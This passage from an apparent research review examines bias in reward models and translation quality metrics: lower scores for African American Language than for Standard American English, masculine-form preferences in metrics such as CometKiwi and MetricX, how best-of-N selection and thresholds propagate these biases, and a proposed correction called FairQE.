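African American Language (AAL) has its own grammar. "He be late" means he is usually late, a speaker can leave out "is", as in "she tired", and a second negative strengthens the first instead of cancelling it. More than 30 million people speak AAL, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). Multilingual tests of reward models count English as one language, so they cannot show whether a model that handles Standard American English (SAE) well also handles AAL well.

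A reward model could harm AAL speakers by ranking the answers to their questions incorrectly. It could also score an answer lower because the answer is in AAL, which harms only users who want answers in AAL.

### A benchmark in two dialects

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models with roughly 2 to 20 billion parameters. Twelve output a score directly, and five derive one from a DPO-trained language model. The test items came from RewardBench, in which each item has a question, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. After removing items that contained program code, which translation would break, the researchers had 1,843 items. They converted these to AAL in two steps:

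1. A system called VALUE applied ten grammatical rules, such as dropping "is". In earlier work, three AAL speakers had checked the rules on more than 2,500 sentence pairs and found each one at least 91.4% accurate.
2. A system called PhonATe applied ten rules that respell words to show pronunciation, such as "deh" for "the". AAL-speaking linguistics students had rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

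Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 pairs of human-written texts. Most pairs consisted of an AAL tweet and a person's rewrite of it in SAE, and the rest came from other online sources and transcribed speech. The pairs have no questions or preferred answers, so the researchers used them in only one of their three experiments, where the reward models scored each text as a reply to an empty question. All three experiments measured scores, not the answers a system would finally show.

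### Accuracy on AAL

To test accuracy, Mire and colleagues converted the question and both answers into African American Language (AAL), then checked whether the chosen answer still scored higher than the rejected one. All 17 reward models did worse on AAL, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Average accuracy fell from 78% to 74%.

In one example, a reward model correctly scored a refusal to answer "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" above the answer "1234". After the conversion rules changed the question to "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and also changed the refusal, the model scored "1234" higher.

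The paper lists eight such reversals. In four of them, the conversion left the question unchanged, so only the new wording of the answers can have changed the result. In one of the four, the question was "Divide 45 by 9". The rules removed "is" from the correct answer and produced "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5." The reward model then scored "22.5" higher. Many people would also find the converted sentence hard to read. The drop in accuracy therefore combines the effects of AAL questions and converted answers, and the experiment does not separate them.

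A shortage of AAL in the training data may be part of the cause. Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier on the public datasets used to train most of these reward models. The classifier gave texts in these datasets an average AAL probability of 5% to 8%, compared with 39% for the human-written AAL texts.

### The same text in two versions

The second experiment compared the scores of the same text in SAE and AAL, regardless of which answer was better. For example, one explanation begins "Identity theft is the unauthorized use" in SAE and "Identity theft the unauthorized use" after conversion to AAL. Mire and colleagues report the result as an effect size, the average difference between the two scores relative to how much scores vary.

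On the converted texts, every reward model scored the SAE versions higher on average, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. If these effect sizes are the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences, and the differences follow a bell curve, the SAE version scored higher in about 67% of pairs for the least affected model and 85% for the most affected.

### An AAL question with an SAE answer

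The third experiment tested whether reward models score an answer higher when it is in the user's own dialect. For example, a model would score an explanation in SAE and the same explanation converted to African American Language as replies to "What identity theft?" When the question was in African American Language, all 17 models scored the SAE answers higher, with an average effect size of 0.57. The average was 0.62 when the question was in SAE, so the dialect of the question made little difference.

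Mire and colleagues conclude that reward models steer conversations towards SAE. But the experiment used only converted answers, so it cannot distinguish a preference for SAE from lower scores for text that the conversion made awkward.

### Converted and human-written text

The human-written pairs gave a very different result from the converted ones. In this table, positive effect sizes favour SAE, and the averages weight all 17 reward models equally.

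| | Converted answers | Human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models favouring SAE | 17 | 6 |
| Reward models favouring AAL | 0 | 11 |
| Range of effect sizes | 0.44 to 1.03 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Average effect size | 0.68 | −0.07 |
| Classifier's AAL probability for the AAL version | 10% | 39% |

Of the 11 reward models that favoured human-written AAL, eight had effect sizes of 0.26 or less in magnitude, and two of those differences were not statistically significant. The other three, with effect sizes from −0.44 to −0.65, all derive their scores from DPO-trained language models. The 12 models that output a score directly had an average effect size of 0.02, which is practically no preference.

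Faults in the conversion probably explain some of the difference. The converted answers contain spellings such as "infermation" and "ufenize" (for "euthanize"), which few AAL speakers would write and which a reward model could reasonably treat as mistakes. The rules also sometimes changed the meaning. In one refusal, they changed "that request" to "no request", so the assistant seemed to refuse every request.

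The classifier's figures support this explanation. The converted texts looked only slightly more like AAL than the originals, whose AAL probability was 6%, yet they received much lower scores. The human-written texts looked far more like AAL and received no consistent penalty. If AAL features alone had caused the lower scores, the human-written texts would more likely have received the larger penalty. However, the classifier was trained on tweets, so it may recognise AAL less reliably in an assistant's formal answers.

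The two sets of texts also differ in other ways. Reward models may favour formal language in an assistant's response but not in a tweet, and they are not usually used to score a text without a question. Mire and colleagues emphasise this mismatch and rely mainly on the converted data, which have the right format. A more direct test would use the rules to convert the SAE versions of the tweets into AAL, then compare the scores of these converted tweets with those of the original AAL tweets. If the converted tweets scored much lower than the originals, the conversion would be at fault.

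Mire and colleagues also checked whether a text's score fell as its AAL probability rose. Among the human-written texts, scores fell for nine of the 17 reward models, which they take as partial support for the results on converted text. But this analysis compares texts with different content, and some topics or tones may be more common in AAL tweets. The paired comparison is better evidence because it holds the content fixed.

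*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* makes the opposite criticism, that artificial AAL underestimates how badly models treat the real dialect. The researchers tested six language models on 17,479 real AAL tweets, and all six preferred to continue AAL text in SAE. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of them chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". This result is a reason not to dismiss the problem as a fault of the conversion. But the six were ordinary language models, not reward models, and another language model, Gemini, had written the SAE versions. Model-written text may be easier for language models to predict than a person's tweet, whatever its dialect. For reward models, the human-written pairs remain the more direct evidence, and they show no general penalty for AAL.

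### Dialect preferences that change with the task

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten newer reward models and changed only the question. The questions came from ReDial, a set of about 1,200 reasoning problems that AAL speakers had rewritten in AAL, so no conversion rules were involved. For each problem, Yang calculated

gap = r(SAE question, correct answer) − r(AAL question, same answer)

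A reward model that responded only to meaning would have an average gap of zero. Eight of the ten had a gap that was statistically distinguishable from zero, but they did not agree on its direction. Five gave higher scores when the question was in SAE and three when it was in AAL. The direction also depended on the task:

| Task | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 |
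| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

The gap for mathematics could be due to chance. The other gaps are statistically significant but small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. The averages also pool raw scores from reward models with different scales, which gives more weight to the models with the widest scales. This is less of a concern because Yang reports that the gap changed direction between tasks for all ten reward models.

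Further training of the underlying language model could also reverse the preference. The research institute Ai2 built two reward models on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The average gap was +0.41 for the one built on the basic version and −0.19 for the one built on the version trained to follow instructions.

Yang then had the reward models score single tokens as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Some tokens, such as "wanna" and "lil", appeared only in the AAL texts, and others, such as "Calculate" and "regardless", appeared only in the SAE texts. AAL-only tokens scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on average than SAE-only tokens. Nine of the ten reward models scored them higher on average, and the tenth showed almost no difference.

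The token test is weaker evidence about dialect than the paired problems, because the two word lists do not match in meaning. "Calculate" is a strange reply to a question about the greatest thing ever, and words from tweets may suit that question better than words from mathematics problems. But the test counts against one simple explanation, that reward models attach a fixed penalty to AAL words wherever they appear. Such a penalty would lower the scores of isolated AAL words and push the gap in the same direction for every task, and Yang found neither effect.

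This makes the problem harder to correct than a uniform penalty would be. If a developer added 0.43 to the scores for all AAL questions, the average gap for algorithm problems would roughly disappear, but the imbalance in favour of AAL in planning would grow from 0.14 to 0.57.

### What best-of-N would do

In best-of-N, all the candidates answer the same question, so a change that shifts all their scores equally doesn't alter which one is selected. Suppose a correct answer scores 3.0 and a wrong one 2.0 when the question is in SAE. If the AAL version of the question lowers both scores by 0.4, the correct answer still wins, by 2.6 to 1.6. If it lowers the correct answer's score by 0.4 but raises the wrong answer's by 0.7, the wrong one wins, by 2.7 to 2.6.

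Yang scored only correct answers, so the gaps do not show whether rankings would change. The gaps would matter directly in a system that compares scores with a fixed threshold, as would the differences in scores between languages.

The accuracy results from Mire and colleagues concern rankings. If a pool held one good and one bad answer like those in the benchmark, the average reward model would choose the good one 78% of the time in SAE and 74% in converted AAL. That 4-point loss is not a reliable estimate for real users, because chatbots usually answer AAL questions in SAE. A test that reflected how people use chatbots would convert only the question. The four unchanged questions suggest that the converted answers may have caused much of the loss. If so, the loss in ordinary use could be smaller.

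The candidate answers may also be worse to begin with for AAL speakers. Yang had eight language models solve the ReDial problems, both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy was 1.5 to 5.7 points lower on the AAL versions in all 16 comparisons. Output selection could narrow this gap if the reward model identified correct answers equally well in both dialects, but it would widen the gap if the reward model also misread the AAL questions.

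The preference for SAE answers matters only if some candidates are in AAL, and by default almost none are. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) counted AAL features in the replies of OLMo-2-7B, an open, preference-trained model. Its normal replies to AAL requests used these features at about 1% of the rate in authentic AAL text. When asked to reply in the user's own variety of English, the model used them at 57% of that rate.

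Best-of-N could therefore override a user's request for AAL. Suppose a user asks for answers in AAL and the model complies in 80% of its samples. If the reward model always scored SAE answers higher, best-of-5 would show an AAL answer only when all five samples were in AAL, which happens 33% of the time. A real reward model might also give credit for following the instruction, which would reduce the harm. Mire and colleagues did not test this, because their questions did not ask for AAL.

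No published study appears to have measured which answers best-of-N selects for AAL speakers, or whether those speakers prefer them to the answers it rejects. Such a study would need AAL speakers to write the questions and judge the answers, which would have to be real samples from a model. For now, the claim that selecting outputs with these reward models harms AAL users is a reasonable inference from the models' scores.

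### How SAE became the default

Preference training is only partly responsible for the lack of AAL in chatbots' answers. Kou and colleagues followed ten families of open models through each stage of training. They gave every model the same requests in several varieties of English and measured how far its replies moved towards the user's variety. On their scale, 1 means the replies differed between varieties as much as the requests did.

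| OLMo-2-7B | British spelling | AAL |
|---|---|---|
| Before any chat training | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| After training on example answers | 0.12 | near 0 |
| After preference training (DPO) | 0.06 | near 0 |

The model hardly matched AAL even at the start, and it had stopped doing so before preference training began. Some matching of British spelling remained at that point, and preference training halved it.

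Kou and colleagues also looked for preferences that do not show in the replies. For each request, they compared a reply that matched the user's variety with an otherwise identical SAE reply, and measured how training had changed the probability of each. After adjusting for each reply's initial probability, they found that DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAL and Singlish (Colloquial Singapore English) in all ten families. They chose this analysis after seeing some of the data. Their planned analysis pointed the same way in nine families but gave a clear result in only two. The preference is probably real, but it is small and makes little difference to replies that are already in SAE.

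Commercial chatbots do not have to default to Standard American English (SAE). Kou and colleagues found that five of them answered Nigerian Pidgin partly in Pidgin, scoring between 0.12 and 0.50, but scored at most 0.009 for African American Language (AAL).

### Whether a model should answer in AAL

Mire and colleagues regard steering towards SAE as a harm in itself, because it treats a white speaker as the norm. SAE speakers get answers in their own dialect without asking. Many AAL speakers already change how they write to get good results from language technology, and this extra work can frustrate them. But a machine that imitates AAL may stereotype AAL speakers or appropriate their language. Mire and colleagues acknowledge these risks and, like Kou and colleagues, think that AAL speakers should decide.

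The largest experiment with AAL speakers found a preference for SAE. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 AAL speakers to answer difficult factual questions about short videos. Each participant received suggestions from one agent that used SAE and another that used AAL, and could accept or ignore each suggestion. The statistical analysis covered about 400 participants who had recognised the AAL agent's dialect. They relied slightly more on the SAE agent (effect size 0.12), trusted it more (0.19), and found it more satisfying (0.20) and less frustrating (0.21). Their preference for SAE was stronger (0.44) when they had to choose between the two agents.

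Some participants described the SAE agent as clearer, more professional or more like a normal AI. Some thought the AAL agent was mocking Black culture, and one said it sounded "like a joke and not natural". Others liked it, including one who wrote that its answers "felt more like me talking". So even if AAL speakers prefer the SAE agent on average, some of them would choose the AAL agent.

The replies in this experiment were short templates that GPT-4 translated into AAL, such as an offer of help followed by a tentative answer. Participants clicked buttons instead of writing to the agent. The result is good evidence about an agent that uses AAL unprompted in a factual task, but weaker evidence about conversations that users start in AAL.

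In a smaller study, *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had three language models rewrite a chatbot's side of 100 dialogues at three strengths of AAL. Twelve university students who regularly used AAL rated the results. The SAE version scored best on every measure, with especially large leads in trustworthiness and suitability for the chatbot's role. Ratings fell as the dialect became heavier, and the heaviest versions relied most on phonetic spelling. Those versions resemble the converted texts that reward models scored poorly, so the reward models' low scores may partly match AAL speakers' own opinion of such writing.

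For speech, by contrast, eight raters preferred a chatbot with an African American voice to one with a standard American voice, and the best combination was an African American voice reading SAE text. Because there were so few raters, all from one university, this is only weak evidence that some people may welcome a familiar voice more than written imitation of their dialect.

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English they would want a language model to use in seven situations. Participants could choose SAE every time, AAL every time, automatic matching, a setting that the user controls, or no preference. They generally favoured either SAE or the user-controlled setting. They leaned towards SAE in formal situations such as email, and were more open to AAL in personal ones. They found automatic matching more acceptable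 for completing text messages than elsewhere.

The survey conflicts with the experiments less than it may seem to. Basoah and colleagues tested a factual task, and the dialogues that Finch and colleagues used included customer service, healthcare and education. The survey's participants would also have tended to want SAE in such settings. None of the three studies shows that AAL speakers want SAE everywhere.

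Some of the preference may reflect how well the models imitate AAL. Sandoval and colleagues also asked 228 Black Americans to rate continuations of real AAL interviews and tweets on a scale from −2 to 2. For the interviews, raters saw more AAL features in GPT-4o mini's continuations (1.18) than in the real speakers' words (0.18), which may mean that the model overdid the dialect. On average, they did not find the generated text mocking or offensive. The main exception was Llama 3's continuations of tweets, which they rated 0.14 for mockery, compared with −0.79 for the originals. The studies by Basoah and colleagues and by Finch and colleagues also used AAL written by language models, so neither can separate dislike of poor imitation from dislike of a machine using AAL at all.

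Stigma and habit may also contribute. One participant in Basoah and colleagues' study said the AAL agent did not seem to know "how to speak proper English". Finch and colleagues suggest that people are used to technology that speaks SAE, and that their preferences could change with experience. Developers should still respect what people say they want now, but have less reason to treat those preferences as permanent.

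Completing a user's text differs from replying to it, because continuing AAL text in SAE changes the user's voice. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* proposes calculating the average difference between a model's internal states after AAL and after SAE text, then adding part of that difference during generation. This required no training and made the six models favour continuations in the matching dialect. The improvement was about twice that of the best alternative; the alternatives included prompting and a decoding method that gives more weight to the user's text. The models' SAE remained largely fluent.

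Kou and colleagues tried to teach the language model to match the user's dialect in its replies. Adding pairs that rewarded dialect answers had no effect until these pairs made up a third of the preference data. The model then also began using dialect with SAE speakers, while its replies to AAL speakers contained less than half as much dialect as the users' own messages. Their alternative also penalises too much dialect, and any dialect in replies to SAE speakers. In a 1-billion-parameter model, it increased matching without a detectable rise in dialect for SAE speakers or a loss in instruction-following. But it matches dialect automatically, which most of the survey's participants did not choose. A setting that the user controls would suit them better, provided that the reward model receives the setting as input when it scores the answers.

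## Translation quality metrics and grammatical gender

Researchers have traced a gender bias in translation scoring through to the outputs that a system selects. English often leaves a person's gender open where another language requires a choice. In "Tymoshenko has worked as a practicing economist and academic", the word "academic" becomes *accademica* in Italian for a woman and *accademico* for a man, unless the translator rewords it as "worked in academia". Some translation systems generate many candidates and show the one that a quality estimation metric scores highest, a form of best-of-N that researchers call quality-aware decoding. If the metric scores masculine forms higher, this selection could make a system use masculine forms for women more often than it already does.

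Gender errors in translation affect both the people described and the users who have to correct the text. In *What the Harm?* (2024), about 90 people edited machine translations to make the gender correct. Correcting to feminine forms took significantly more time and editing than correcting to masculine forms, and so cost more. The usual measures of gender bias did not reflect these differences, so the percentages below do not measure how much extra work women face.

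### Scores when the gender is unknown

Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, tested 11 metrics on translations out of English. Seven were specialised models from the CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX families. The other four were general language models (Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o) with a prompt asking for a score from 0 to 100. The test sentences came from three datasets:

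- **MT-GenEval** has Wikipedia sentences with translations into Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.
- **GATE** has sentences that linguists wrote, with translations into French, Italian and Spanish.
- **mGeNTE** has gendered and gender-neutral translations into German, Italian and Spanish.

In the first two datasets, professional translators supplied a feminine and a masculine version of each translation, identical except for the gendered words. Any difference in score must therefore come from those words. When the English gives no clue to the person's gender, both versions are equally good, and the ratio

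score of the feminine version / score of the masculine version

should be 1. It was significantly below 1 for almost every metric and language. The only exceptions on MT-GenEval were the two MetricX models in German.

*FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on parts of the same datasets with some newer metrics. The table shows the average ratio for four of these metrics. The German, Hindi and Arabic sentences come from MT-GenEval and the others from GATE, so differences between languages may be partly due to the different sentences.

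| Metric | German | Hindi | Arabic | Spanish | Italian | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.979 | 0.978 |
| CometKiwi 23 XL | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.903 |
| MetricX 24 XL | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.970 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with a prompt | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.970 | 0.966 |

A ratio of 0.98 can still matter for best-of-N, which depends more on how often the masculine version wins than on the size of the gap. Jang and colleagues also report how much the ratio varies between sentences. If the ratios follow a bell curve, CometKiwi 22 scored the masculine version higher in about 60% of the German pairs and 73% of the French ones.

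The experiments do not establish where the preference comes from. The specialised metrics were trained on human ratings, and the raters may have marked feminine translations down. But general language models, which were not trained specifically to imitate those ratings, also gave masculine versions higher scores, so biased ratings are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The models' training text may simply have contained more masculine forms. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with OpenAI's stronger reasoning model o3 did not remove the preference, and the ratios still lay between 0.966 and 0.977. Zaranis and colleagues found that the preference grew with model size within the CometKiwi family and among the three open language models.

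Most metrics also scored gender-neutral translations below gendered ones, again except for MetricX and Mistral 7B. In Jang and colleagues' tests, CometKiwi 22 scored neutral versions about 3% lower in all three languages. Zaranis and colleagues argue that neutral versions should score higher, or at least equally, because they leave gender unspecified, as the English does. That seems right about meaning, but the lower scores are weaker evidence of bias than the differences between feminine and masculine versions, because neutral wording often requires more than a changed ending. The scores could partly reflect longer or less natural sentences.

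In *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation*, Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative by asking five language models whether a translation was gender-neutral, rather than whether it was good. All five were more accurate when they first labelled each phrase that referred to people.

### Errors when the text states the gender

If the sentence begins "In her thirties, Tymoshenko has worked", only the feminine form is correct. Zaranis and colleagues counted an error whenever a metric did not score the correct form higher, including ties. They also tested cases where only the preceding sentence reveals the gender. The specialised metrics normally read one sentence at a time, so they put the preceding English sentence before both the source and the translation.

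The first two columns below cover gender stated in the same sentence, and the last two cover gender stated in the preceding sentence.

| Metric | All errors, same sentence | Feminine errors per masculine error | Errors on masculine, preceding sentence | Errors on feminine, preceding sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 11% | 1.70 | 32% | 25% |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 0.87 | 9% | 19% |
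| xCOMET XL | 10% | 1.81 | 11% | 45% |
| MetricX 23 XL | 12% | 1.19 | 17% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 1.15 | 24% | 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 1.13 | 79% | 96% |

All of the 11 metrics except CometKiwi 23 XXL made more errors on feminine sentences than on masculine ones when the gender clue was in the same sentence. The ratios of feminine to masculine errors are averages over eight languages, and some are based on very few errors. In German, for example, CometKiwi 23 XXL had a ratio of 0.286, which would result from two feminine errors and seven masculine ones.

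The disparities were mostly larger when the clue was in the preceding sentence. Zaranis and colleagues tried to reduce the specialised metrics' errors by translating that sentence as well, so that the input no longer mixed English and Italian in the same passage. For CometKiwi 22, this reduced the overall error rate from 28% to 19%, but only masculine sentences benefited. Errors on those fell from 32% to 10%, while errors on feminine sentences rose from 25% to 28%. A developer who checked only the overall rate would have seen only an improvement. Zaranis and colleagues suspect that the translated context pushed the metric towards masculine forms.

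They report that CometKiwi 22 then made 6.68 times as many errors on feminine sentences as on masculine ones. That figure is the average of each language's ratio, so languages with very few masculine errors raise it. Dividing the average feminine error rate by the average masculine error rate gives 2.8, which more fairly describes the typical disparity.

The size of a newer metric can matter more than its date. Jang and colleagues found that when gender was stated in the same sentence, MetricX 24 XL chose the correct form in 94.2% of Arabic pairs, but the smaller MetricX 24 L did so in only 34.1%, well below chance.

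### Parity without discrimination

Mistral 7B usually gave the masculine and feminine versions of a translation the same score. It therefore appeared almost perfectly fair when the gender was unknown, with an average ratio of 0.9961, but failed to pick the correct form in 74% of cases where the sentence stated the gender. The prompted language models tended to give round scores such as 85, 90, 95 and 100, which are too coarse to reflect one changed word ending. When the clue to the gender was in the preceding sentence, Mistral gave tied scores on 85% of pairs and GPT-4o on 38%.

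A metric like this does not push selection towards either gender, but it can't correct a translation that has the wrong one. If two candidates tie, the outcome depends on the system's tie-breaking rule. Keeping the candidate that the translation model gave the higher probability would pass on that model's bias. Breaking ties at random would be better. Ties account for 38 of the 44 percentage points in GPT-4o's overall error rate with preceding context, so random tie-breaking would reduce that rate to about 25%. This is still higher than the 14% for CometKiwi 23 XXL, which rarely tied.

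MetricX 23 may appear fair partly because its developers added synthetic training examples in which human reference translations received perfect scores. Zaranis and colleagues suggest that this made the metric good at recognising reference translations and less sensitive to small edits. Both versions in each test pair were human references, so both would score well. The researchers therefore judge a metric on parity and error rate together. MetricX 23 XL does reasonably well on both, with errors on only 12% of sentences that stated the gender.

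Using human references could also have created a bias that would not appear with machine output. To check, the researchers used Google Translate to translate sentences that state the gender, kept pairs in which both translations had the correct gender and similar quality, and scored them again. In all eight languages, CometKiwi 22 scored the feminine translations 0.2% to 0.4% lower on average than the masculine ones. Other metrics were less consistent, and CometKiwi 23 XXL scored the French feminine translations 2.4% higher.

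### Filtering with a threshold

Developers also use these metrics to decide which translations are good enough to train on. In an example from Zaranis and colleagues, a minimum score of 0.8 kept 75% of masculine translations but only 63% of equally valid feminine ones. If a developer began with equal numbers of each, 54% of the translations used to train the model would be masculine.

A modest difference in average scores is enough to cause this gap in pass rates. If the scores follow bell curves with the same spread, pass rates of 75% and 63% correspond to averages about a third of a standard deviation apart. The size of the gap depends on how many translations score close to the threshold. With a very low threshold, nearly all translations would pass and the two rates would almost match.

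### Selecting from 50 candidates

To measure the effect on final outputs, Zaranis and colleagues used TowerInstruct, a language model specialised for translation. They took MT-GenEval sentences about women and men and removed the preceding sentence that would have revealed the gender. For each one they did the following:

1. They produced one translation by greedy decoding as a baseline.
2. They sampled 50 candidates, excluding any token with a probability below 0.02.
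3. They scored the candidates with a quality estimation metric and kept the highest-scoring one.
4. They checked whether the gender in the translation matched the person's gender in the removed context.

Nothing in the input to TowerInstruct or the metric indicated the correct gender, so a wrong form is not a comprehension error. The experiment measures which gender the system defaults to. A system that used each gender half the time would have a gap of zero between its feminine and masculine match rates. The results below, from the revised 2025 paper, cover six target languages.

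| Procedure | Feminine match rate minus masculine match rate |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | −45.7 points |
| Best-of-50 with CometKiwi 22 | −46.8 points |
| Best-of-50 with CometKiwi 23 XXL | −43.5 points |

Selection with CometKiwi 22 widened the gap by 1.1 points, while selection with CometKiwi 23 XXL narrowed it by 2.2 points. Measured translation quality rose for both genders with either metric. According to the paper's introduction, this kind of selection amplifies gender bias while improving quality, but the paper's figures show that amplification for only one of the two metrics.

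Almost all of the gap existed before any selection. Replacing CometKiwi 22 with CometKiwi 23 XXL would reduce it by 3.3 points and leave more than 40. The problem persists in newer translation models. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tested several language models and translation systems on Basque, which has no grammatical gender, and found a systematic preference for masculine forms.

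Selection may have had only a small effect because the candidates also differed in word choice, fluency and accuracy, and these differences can easily outweigh a gender preference worth one or two percent of the score. If every pool held both genders and the candidates differed in nothing else, a metric with any consistent preference for masculine forms would select them every time, and the gap would be −100 points. For some sentences, TowerInstruct may also have given one gender such a high probability that all 50 candidates used it, so selection could not change the gender.

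Greedy decoding produced the baseline and sampling produced the candidates, so sampling may itself have changed how often feminine forms appeared. Using a random candidate from each pool of 50 as the baseline would isolate the metric's effect. Because the changes were only one to two points, the choice of baseline could affect even their direction.

CometKiwi 23 XXL also narrowed the gap, although it had the strongest masculine preference in its family on the paired translations, which would suggest a wider gap. A metric's bias on the paired translations need not predict its effect on selection, because the pairs differ only in their gendered words, while the candidates in selection differ in many ways.

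### Selection with more information

The first version of the paper, from October 2024, reported a similar experiment with five languages and CometKiwi 23 XL as the second metric. It also included a test in which the metrics, but not the translation model, were given the preceding sentence. The last two columns show quality as measured by COMET-22, which compares a translation with a human reference.

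| Procedure | Feminine matches | Masculine matches | Quality, feminine | Quality, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 48% | 93% | 87.1 | 88.9 |
| CometKiwi 22 | 46% | 93% | 87.8 | 89.4 |
| CometKiwi 23 XL | 54% | 90% | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| CometKiwi 22 with context | 56% | 92% | 86.4 | 87.7 |
| CometKiwi 23 XL with context | 57% | 93% | 86.5 | 87.8 |

The last three rows all have a gap of 36 points, but for different reasons. Without context, CometKiwi 23 XL gained six points on feminine sentences and lost three on masculine ones. With context, it gained nine points on feminine sentences and lost none on masculine ones. Information about the person therefore helped women more than changing the metric did, but it reduced measured quality to below that of greedy decoding. Zaranis and colleagues suggest training metrics to use context, since the ones they tested were trained to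 score single sentences.

*First the worst*, an earlier study, also changed only how the system generates and selects translations. It constrained beam search to produce candidates with more varied gender, then reranked them using gender clues in the source sentence. This addresses both a lack of feminine candidates and a selector that does not use the clues. It cannot help when the source contains no clues. A system could then ask the user or show both forms.

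The quality gains are less certain than the table suggests because COMET-22 and CometKiwi belong to the same family. Selecting translations with one metric and evaluating them with a related one can inflate the results, a problem that *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) calls metric interference. In the first version of Zaranis and colleagues' paper, BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference, fell from 35.1 to 30.8 on feminine sentences and from 42.5 to 37.1 on masculine ones after selection with CometKiwi 22. This fall does not prove that quality declined, because BLEU also penalises good translations that use different words. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) took a more careful approach, using CometKiwi 22 only for selection and evaluating the results with several other metrics, plus human raters for English to Japanese.

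### FairQE

Jang and colleagues propose FairQE, which corrects an existing metric without retraining it. For each translation, it works as follows:

1. A language model looks for words in the source and the translation that bear on a person's gender, and decides whether the source states the gender or leaves it open. If it finds no such words, FairQE keeps the metric's original score.
2. A language model writes versions of the translation in the other genders, including a neutral one where possible, by changing only the gendered words.
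3. The ordinary metric scores every version. A language model separately grades the original translation, with instructions to ignore gender where the source leaves it open and to penalise a mismatch where the source states it.
4. FairQE combines the two scores and relies more on the language model's grade when the ordinary metric seems more biased.

For a source that leaves the gender open, the bias b is the difference between the metric's highest and lowest scores across the versions. The combined score is

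final score = w × language model's score + (1 − w) × metric's score, where w = 5b / (1 + 5b)

When the source states the gender, b instead measures how far the metric scored a wrong version above a correct one.

Suppose the source leaves the gender open and a metric gives the masculine version 0.85, the feminine version 0.80 and the neutral version 0.82. Then b is 0.05 and w is 0.2. If the language model gives both gendered versions 0.95, their final scores are 0.87 and 0.83. The ratio of the feminine score to the masculine score improves from 0.941 to 0.954, but the masculine version still scores higher, so best-of-N would select it. Whenever the two versions share the same w and get the same language model score, the formula shrinks the difference between them but cannot remove or reverse it, because w is always below 1. FairQE is therefore better suited to thresholds and average scores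 than to choosing between two candidates that differ only in gender.

In tests where the gender was unknown, FairQE raised CometKiwi 22's average ratio over six languages from 0.985 to 0.994, and CometKiwi 23 XL's from 0.955 to 0.980. In German, CometKiwi 23 XL's ratio went from 0.991 to 1.022, which is further from parity, in the other direction. One likely reason is that FairQE sometimes treats feminine and masculine versions differently. In a Spanish example about "adventurers", it detected a gender cue when given the feminine translation, *aventureras*, but not when given the masculine one, *aventureros*, which can also refer to a mixed group. It raised the feminine score from 0.747 to 0.842 and left the masculine score at 0.761. Some of the average improvement may therefore come from errors that favour the feminine version.

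FairQE had a larger effect when the source stated the gender. With CometKiwi 22, the share of pairs in which the correct form scored higher rose from 55.3% to 74.0% in Hindi. The increases were smaller in Arabic (95.0% to 97.3%) and German (99.2% to 99.7%), where the share was already high. Neutral translations gained less. Their relative scores with CometKiwi 22 rose by less than one percentage point in each of three languages, and stayed below those of gendered translations with both metrics that Jang and colleagues tried.

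The correction did not reduce agreement with human ratings of general quality. On English-to-German translations, the average of several agreement measures rose from 0.743 for CometKiwi 22 alone to 0.812 with FairQE. Prompting the same language model to grade translations directly gave 0.830, but with a stronger masculine preference. Much of the improvement in agreement may therefore come from adding a capable language model, regardless of how that model handles gender.

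Jang and colleagues describe FairQE as a tool for offline evaluation, and they tested its scores but not the translations a system would select with it. Scoring 100 translations took 176 calls to GPT-4.1-mini and cost about 9 cents. At that rate, choosing from 50 candidates would take 88 calls and cost nearly 5 cents per sentence. That is cheap enough for checking a dataset but expensive for a service that translates millions of sentences.

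## Whose votes and opinions count: PRISM, HUMAINE and reward models

Best-of-N chooses one answer to one question. A company makes the same kind of choice when it compares several models or sampling settings by average vote and gives everyone the winner, but that choice affects every answer each user gets. As in the egg example, the majority's taste can decide the outcome for everyone, so the result depends on who the raters are and what they happened to ask.

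### PRISM

Few public datasets of human preferences record much about the raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes one that does. Its 1,500 participants were English speakers recruited through Prolific and born in 75 countries. The American and British participants roughly matched the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, quotas kept the number of participants from each region similar. Even so, 65% of all participants were white.

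The study worked as follows:

1. Participants answered a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a language model.
2. Most then held up to six conversations. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to them, and two were about something controversial in their community.
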